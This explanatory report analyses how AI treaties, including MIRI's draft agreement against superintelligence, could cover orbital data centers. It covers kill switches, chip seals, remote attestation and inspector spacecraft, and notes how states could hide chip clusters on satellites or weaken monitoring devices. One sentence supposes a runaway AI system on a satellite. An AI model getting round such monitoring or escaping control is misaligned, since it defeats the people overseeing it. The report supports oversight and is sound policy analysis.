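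Article I of the Outer Space Treaty supports part of this complaint. It requires states to use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. But it does not give any country a share of the orbits or the profits, and it makes space free for all states to use. A country without rockets could cite the article in negotiations but could hardly use it to stop a launch.

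One reply is that orbital computing could help countries that are short of electricity. Rwanda's grid capacity is well under one gigawatt, so it could not power one of the largest AI data centers. A satellite generates its own power, and Rwandans would need only a connection to use its computers.

The Space Review rejects a broader version of this reply, that poorer countries could buy access to orbital computing instead of building their own. It reports that during the conflict with Iran, commercial satellite companies stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the American government. A country that relied on another country's orbital data centers could lose access in the same way.

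Both sides' claims already hold for cloud computing. A Rwandan company can rent computing in Virginia without using any Rwandan electricity, and the United States could order the supplier to cut it off. Orbital computing would help Rwanda mainly if it were cheaper or easier to reach than data centers abroad, and would make the country more dependent mainly if it replaced data centers that Rwanda or a friendly neighbor could have hosted.

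Losing the chance to host data centers matters more to middle powers, countries such as Canada and Australia that are rich enough to build them but have no leading AI companies. Leicht has urged these countries to host American data centers in return for guaranteed access to AI. A country that hosts them well builds a reputation that helps it win more projects, and its police and power companies have some control over the machines. If AI companies can launch satellites instead, they don't need to accept a host country's terms. Leicht therefore advises middle powers to make deals quickly, while data centers on the ground are still the best option.

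He also suggests that they build launch sites. Many orbital data centers would fly over the poles, so their rockets would need a clear path north or south over the sea. Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia have suitable coasts. A country with a launch site can decide what leaves from it. New Zealand, for example, requires a permit for each payload and does not allow any that contribute to nuclear weapons programs.

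But Rocket Lab's Electron, the rocket that flies from New Zealand, carries only about 300 kilograms. A launch site would give a country real influence over orbital computing only if a rocket as large and cheap as Starship flew from it. For now, the country would have to persuade SpaceX to launch there, and SpaceX would still need an American license for every launch.

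## What international rules have been proposed, and would they work?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, and none deals specifically with orbital data centers. Researchers have drafted AI agreements for data centers on the ground, and others have suggested separate rules for orbit. A few changes of wording would extend the AI drafts to satellites, but checking compliance in orbit would be harder because inspectors cannot visit.

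### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require its approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

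The draft also requires countries to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a "covered chip cluster") in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

The test satellites that Starcloud and Google have launched fall well below this limit, but a Starmind satellite would exceed it. If its 72 chips match those in Nvidia's GB300 rack, one satellite would have the processing power of about 246 H100s (3,888,000 ÷ 15,824). Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about two years. At similar efficiency, a Starmind satellite would reach 10²² in about half a day and 10²⁴ in about seven weeks. The slow laser links between satellites would not prevent such training, because one satellite could do it alone.

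### Clauses that assume a building

The draft does not mention computing in orbit, and several of its clauses would not work there.

| Clause | What it requires | Problem in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV | American and Chinese inspectors, present at the site, approve larger training runs | Nobody can be present |
| Article V | Inspectors can reach every cluster, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport | Nobody can reach it |
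| Article V | Chips count as working until officials certify their destruction | Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere |
| Article VII | Inspectors and instruments on site continuously check how operators use the chips | Only remote checks are possible |
| Article X | The country where a suspected site is located grants access within 24 hours | The satellite is in no country |

The limits on training would still apply, because each party promises not to permit oversized training runs by any entity "within its jurisdiction", and the United States has jurisdiction over a satellite on its registry. But the draft also requires every covered cluster to be accessible to physical inspection. Taken literally, that requirement forbids a Starmind satellite regardless of what it computes.

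A ban on launching AI chips into orbit may be the simplest solution. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, and the coalition's technical body must approve the transfer. A launch would presumably count as a transfer, so the technical body could refuse it. Rival governments can see rocket launches, though they couldn't always tell whether a satellite carried AI chips. The obstacle is political, since the United States has just licensed a million of these satellites.

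### Finding satellites and checking their work

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks and compares how eight proposals handle them. The last column of the table adds what would change in orbit.

| Task | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Few companies make them, so inspectors can follow each chip | The same until launch |
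| Find hidden chips | Satellite images reliably show sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones | Telescopes and radar find satellites, but may not show what is inside |
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | Inspectors on site, with complete shutdown as a last resort | Remote monitoring and devices fitted before launch |

On the ground, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, the data centers become smaller and harder to tell from ordinary buildings. They cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI that located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

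The search is easier in orbit because there are far fewer satellites than buildings that could hide a small data center. A satellite's solar panels also limit what it can run. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts (16 × 700 watts), so a satellite that generates less cannot run them all at full power. But some large communications satellites generate more than that, and newer chips do more work per watt. A government could therefore hide a covered cluster on a satellite it described as a relay.

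Checking the work is harder in orbit. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can control monitored data centers because inspectors have continuing access to the chips. If monitoring fails, the operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. Inspectors cannot physically inspect chips in a satellite, and a fleet of thousands of satellites has no shared power supply to cut.

Only four of the eight proposals include kill switches, while seven rely on on-site inspectors. The one that doesn't rely on inspectors, a 2025 plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, uses methods such as kill switches and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, so it would probably need the least rewriting to cover data centers in orbit.

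Underwater data centers raise a similar problem. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider whether a country could secretly train a leading model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They find power and cooling manageable, but training on that scale needs constant hands-on repairs. Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

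Other governments would probably have the best chance of noticing an underwater data center during construction and maintenance. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Launch sites could serve as a similar checkpoint for orbital data centers, but these would be harder to inspect physically once deployed. An operator can raise an underwater data center, as Microsoft did off Orkney in 2020 after two years, and could let inspectors open it, whereas operators do not normally bring satellites back.

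### Could a spacecraft do the inspecting?

A robotic inspector could fly close to a satellite to check compliance with the Outer Space Treaty. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) finds that sun-synchronous orbits are especially hard to inspect, because a small number of targets there would take up a large share of the total effort. Most of the planned data centers would use these orbits.

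Fuel is probably part of the difficulty. A spacecraft needs fairly little fuel to change its altitude but a lot to tilt its orbit. If it travels at speed v, tilting the orbit by an angle θ requires a change in velocity of 2v × sin(θ/2). At 7.5 kilometers per second, a 45-degree tilt takes 2 × 7.5 × sin(22.5°), or about 5.7 kilometers per second, more than half of what a rocket needs to reach orbit.

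An inspector launched into the same kind of orbit as the data centers would avoid most of this cost. It might still need many days to reach its target, so the paper proposes a "hold-your-orbit" period during which the target must not change its orbit.

An inspection spacecraft would reveal little about a satellite's computing. Its instruments might detect nuclear material from outside the satellite, but a prohibited training run gives off the same heat as permitted work. The paper suggests that inspections on Earth could save a lot of effort. For computing, that means inspecting at the factory or the launch site.

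### "Jurisdiction or control"

Arms-control treaties have long covered activities outside a country's territory. Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. The safeguards apply to activities within a country's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere".

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, uses similar wording, requiring each party to prevent nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". A 1963 test ban contains the same words and expressly includes outer space. Scher and colleagues quote the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections "in the territory or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a party.

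An AI agreement could copy the phrase "jurisdiction or control." If an American company sold an orbiting satellite to a Brazilian one, the United States would keep jurisdiction, but the people in control would be in Brazil. Under that clause, the United States would have to prevent prohibited training on board, and Brazil arguably would too. The clause would also make it harder to escape the agreement by registering a satellite in a country that had not joined.

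Brazil's duty is uncertain because the treaties refer to control by a state, and a private company's control may not count. Drafters could remove the doubt by explicitly covering satellites that a party's companies operate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable rule requiring parties to extend their criminal law to their nationals anywhere in the world.

Article X of the institute's draft needs the new wording most. Because a satellite is not located in any country, the article should make the party with jurisdiction or control over it responsible for granting access. Inspectors would then know which government to ask, but that government couldn't take them to the satellite.

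### What inspectors could check before launch

Before launch, inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers and test the shutdown device. They could also check the speed of the laser terminals, because the institute's draft treats machines with links faster than 25 gigabits per second as one cluster. They could then seal the computer.

There are good precedents for this. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material.

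Distance also makes monitoring devices harder to tamper with. The owner of a data center on the ground can open a machine and try to bypass its monitoring device, but once a satellite is in orbit, its owner can attack the device only through software, unless a servicing spacecraft visits. Scher and colleagues expect that developing strong monitoring devices for chips will take another two to five years. A version for satellites might be somewhat easier to develop, because it would need less protection against physical tampering.

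An inspection before launch cannot show what the operator will run afterwards. Other governments would depend on the monitoring device for that, and a country determined to cheat could weaken the device or hide extra chips before the inspectors arrived. Inspections could also expose chip designs or military equipment.

The number of satellites would also make inspection difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as the most straightforward verification method, with the strongest precedent, but labor-intensive. If a million satellites each lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch nearly 550 replacements a day. Inspectors would have to check a random sample, as they did with missile warheads under the START treaty of 1991.

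### Five proposals for orbit

Most of the proposals written for orbit deal with data, safety or access to space, and would not limit AI development.

| Proposal | Whose jurisdiction it relies on | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Digital flag state | The state of registry | Every country whose data laws would stop applying |
| Functional neutrality and a data commons | Any country affected, with international rules for the commons | Nearly all countries with satellites |
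| Shared facility | Each partner, for its own equipment and people | The partner governments |
| Certification before scaling | The state that licenses the operator | That state |
| Disclosure duties | The state that licenses the operator | Each licensing state |

### A digital flag state

Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, proposed the "digital flag state" in Bloomberg Law. Under his proposal, a satellite licensed in the United States would count as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at ground stations, which he compared to customs gates. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that its hardware was isolated and that nobody had tampered with it.

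Yaffe wants to reassure banks that their data is not "exported" whenever a satellite crosses a border. Even without his rule, a satellite doesn't come under a country's law by flying over it, but the rule could help companies comply with data-localization laws. For example, if India treated satellites on its registry as Indian soil, payment companies could store their records on them. India could make that change without other countries' consent.

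The EU's GDPR now applies to a French company's data even while an American satellite is processing it. Under the rest of Yaffe's proposal, only American law would apply until the data returned to Earth. An operator could then register its satellites in a country with permissive laws and do things in orbit that its customers' own countries forbid.

Yaffe would presumably answer that regulators keep control at the ground stations. But a company could send personal data into orbit, train a model on it there and bring down only the model. His cryptographic proof would show that the hardware was secure, but not that the operator had used the data lawfully. The EU has little reason to agree to a rule that would suspend its own law.

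### Functional neutrality and a data commons

In JURIST, Sharma proposes a principle of "functional neutrality", under which rules would depend on what a system does, regardless of where it is. Much AI and data law already works this way, so the principle alone would change little. His bigger proposal is for the United Nations to designate certain layers of orbit as an "International Data Commons", where no single country or company could control critical computing.

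This conflicts with the state of registry's control over its satellites, and a UN resolution cannot override the Outer Space Treaty. Governments have never amended that treaty, and an amendment would bind only those that accepted it. They could write a new treaty instead, but it might attract few members. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, has fewer than 20 parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

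Sharma compares his commons to Antarctica, which is a better precedent. In 1959, 12 countries agreed to set aside their territorial disputes there and let one another's observers inspect their stations. But there were few stations, and none was part of a commercial industry. Sharma writes that the world cannot wait decades for a "Space GDPR", but his commons could easily take as long.

He also wants international law to require observer algorithms in the hardware to prove in real time that a satellite complies with privacy laws. An algorithm could report simple facts, such as how many chips were running, but it could not reliably determine whether a customer's consent was valid or which law should prevail when two countries disagreed.

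### A shared facility

Governments could share an orbital data center under an agreement like the one for the International Space Station. Each partner would keep jurisdiction over its own equipment and people, and countries outside the partnership would not have to consent.

A facility like this could also support an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips if either withdrew from it. If each country supplied half of a shared facility, the two could test the switches there on a small scale before fitting them elsewhere.

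Private operators have no reason to join a shared international facility. SpaceX got its license from one government in ten months and has no partners to consult. The facility might suit joint research, but commercial fleets would remain outside it. American law has also restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, so Congress would probably have to approve a project that included both countries.

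### Certification before scaling

Shi and Christensen recommend that the FCC license large constellations in phases, with partial grants and no waivers of its usual rules. They worry that small risks add up. If an operator has a million satellites and disposes of 99 percent of them properly, 10,000 dead ones stay in orbit. If each of the million has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, the operator should expect about 1,000 collisions. Under phased licensing, an operator could show how well its first few hundred satellites performed before it launched more.

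The FCC has approved satellites in stages before. In December 2022, it approved 7,500 of the 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites that SpaceX had requested and deferred a decision on the rest. For Starmind, it authorized all one million satellites, but SpaceX must apply again before using the higher orbits.

Companies can reasonably object that they need to know the final size of a constellation before they spend billions on factories. But SpaceX has said that it would start on a smaller scale, and its license does not require any working satellites until 2033. A harder problem is that phased licensing in the United States would not bind China.

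Their proposal is about safety in orbit. An article in National Law Review suggests similar rules for the computing, with certification before deployment, incident reports and standards for remote attestation. In remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, so that someone on the ground can verify the statement. This could show that the approved monitoring software was still in place, but not that the computing was harmless.

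The US government could include such a test in the "Space Commerce Certification" that the Commerce Department's space office proposed in March 2026. Shi and Christensen describe the certification as covering orbital data centers. It is voluntary, and Congress has not given the office the power to make it compulsory.

### Disclosure duties

The Lowy Institute article on attacks against data centers proposes that operators publish how many satellites they have, where those satellites fly and when they will come down. Operators would also disclose how they use radio frequencies, how their satellites avoid collisions and which ground stations they depend on. Each government could add these duties to its licenses.

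Publishing information about ground stations would help an attacker find a network's weak points. Operators could give that information to regulators in confidence and publish the rest, much of which telescopes can reveal anyway.

The list also leaves out computing, so an operator could comply fully without saying how many AI chips it had in orbit or who used them. The institute's draft AI agreement would require a register of each cluster's location and the type and number of its chips, updated every 90 days. Governments could add a simpler version to the UN's register of space objects, which currently requires no more detail about a satellite's purpose than its "general function". The General Assembly recommended extra entries for that register in 2007, so it could recommend these too without a new treaty, but governments could ignore the recommendation.

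### Proposals for the United States alone

Tokos calls for a task force of American agencies to examine the market, the environmental effects and the feasibility of large space projects. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks, and LaRivee and Petit want it to look more closely at space companies and their data partnerships. They report that Gulf investors bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of shares in SpaceX's $85 billion offering.

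Both proposals would be much easier to adopt than a treaty. The investment review might reveal a foreign owner with access to sensitive data, but LaRivee and Petit concede that the Gulf investments do not by themselves give the investors control of the infrastructure. Neither proposal would let another country check what an American satellite was computing.

### What the UN, the United States and China have done

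By late 2026, none of the main international forums was known to have adopted rules for orbital computing.

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which drafted the space treaties, is the obvious place to negotiate rules for data centers in orbit. It has more than 100 members and decides by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. Its 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities took about a decade to negotiate and are voluntary. The item on its recent agenda closest to orbital computing is about the effect of large satellite constellations on astronomy.

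The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works on both space and AI, but LaRivee and Petit wrote in August 2026 that bodies like it "are not yet addressing space data governance".

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could carry a warning about a runaway AI system on a satellite, but it does not give either country a right to inspect the other's computers.

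It does resemble an early step toward the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. That step combines secure communication channels with confidential annual reports on the location and capacity of data centers. The two governments could include satellites in these reports from the start.

### Why launching states might refuse

The countries best able to launch data centers would give up the most under strict rules. In Shi and Christensen's table of known plans, American companies account for about 1.16 million satellites, while companies in China, India and Japan together account for about 2,800. The table leaves out China's two large filings for constellations, whose purpose is unclear. Countries without rockets would benefit from strict rules but have little to offer in return except access to their markets.

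A moratorium on large orbital data centers would run into this problem. It would protect countries that cannot launch yet by holding back the companies that can. Some of SpaceX's competitors also have a reason to stay quiet. Tokos points out that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon, rely on SpaceX to launch their satellites.

Launching states also distrust one another. If the United States accepted inspections and China refused, American companies would have to pay for inspections and risk exposing their secrets, while Chinese companies would not. China has the same worry about the United States. Both countries might refuse to go first, even if they would rather have an agreement that bound everyone than have none.

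Agreement is probably easiest before the fleets exist, because governments are more willing to give up something they do not yet have. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower was known to have put there. It still allowed reconnaissance satellites, which were aboard 48 of the world's 121 orbital launch attempts in the 12 months before the treaty opened for signature in 1967, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*.

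Rules for orbital computing may soon become harder to introduce. SpaceX plans its first Starmind launch for 2027. After that, it will have customers and expensive hardware to protect, and governments will not be able to add a monitoring device to any satellite already in orbit. Technical standards will also be harder to agree on later. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* urges companies and standards bodies to agree on common formats for satellite data before each operator builds its own system.

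Negotiating early is also risky, because governments could spend years on rules for an industry that never becomes competitive, or write them for the wrong technology. This is a reason to start with disclosure, which would waste little effort if the large constellations were never launched.

If the United States and China agreed to restrict AI training on the ground, each would fear that the other might continue in orbit, so both would want the rules to cover satellites. In the institute's draft, these two countries form the first Executive Council and each has a veto. They could settle the rules for orbit between themselves before other countries joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.
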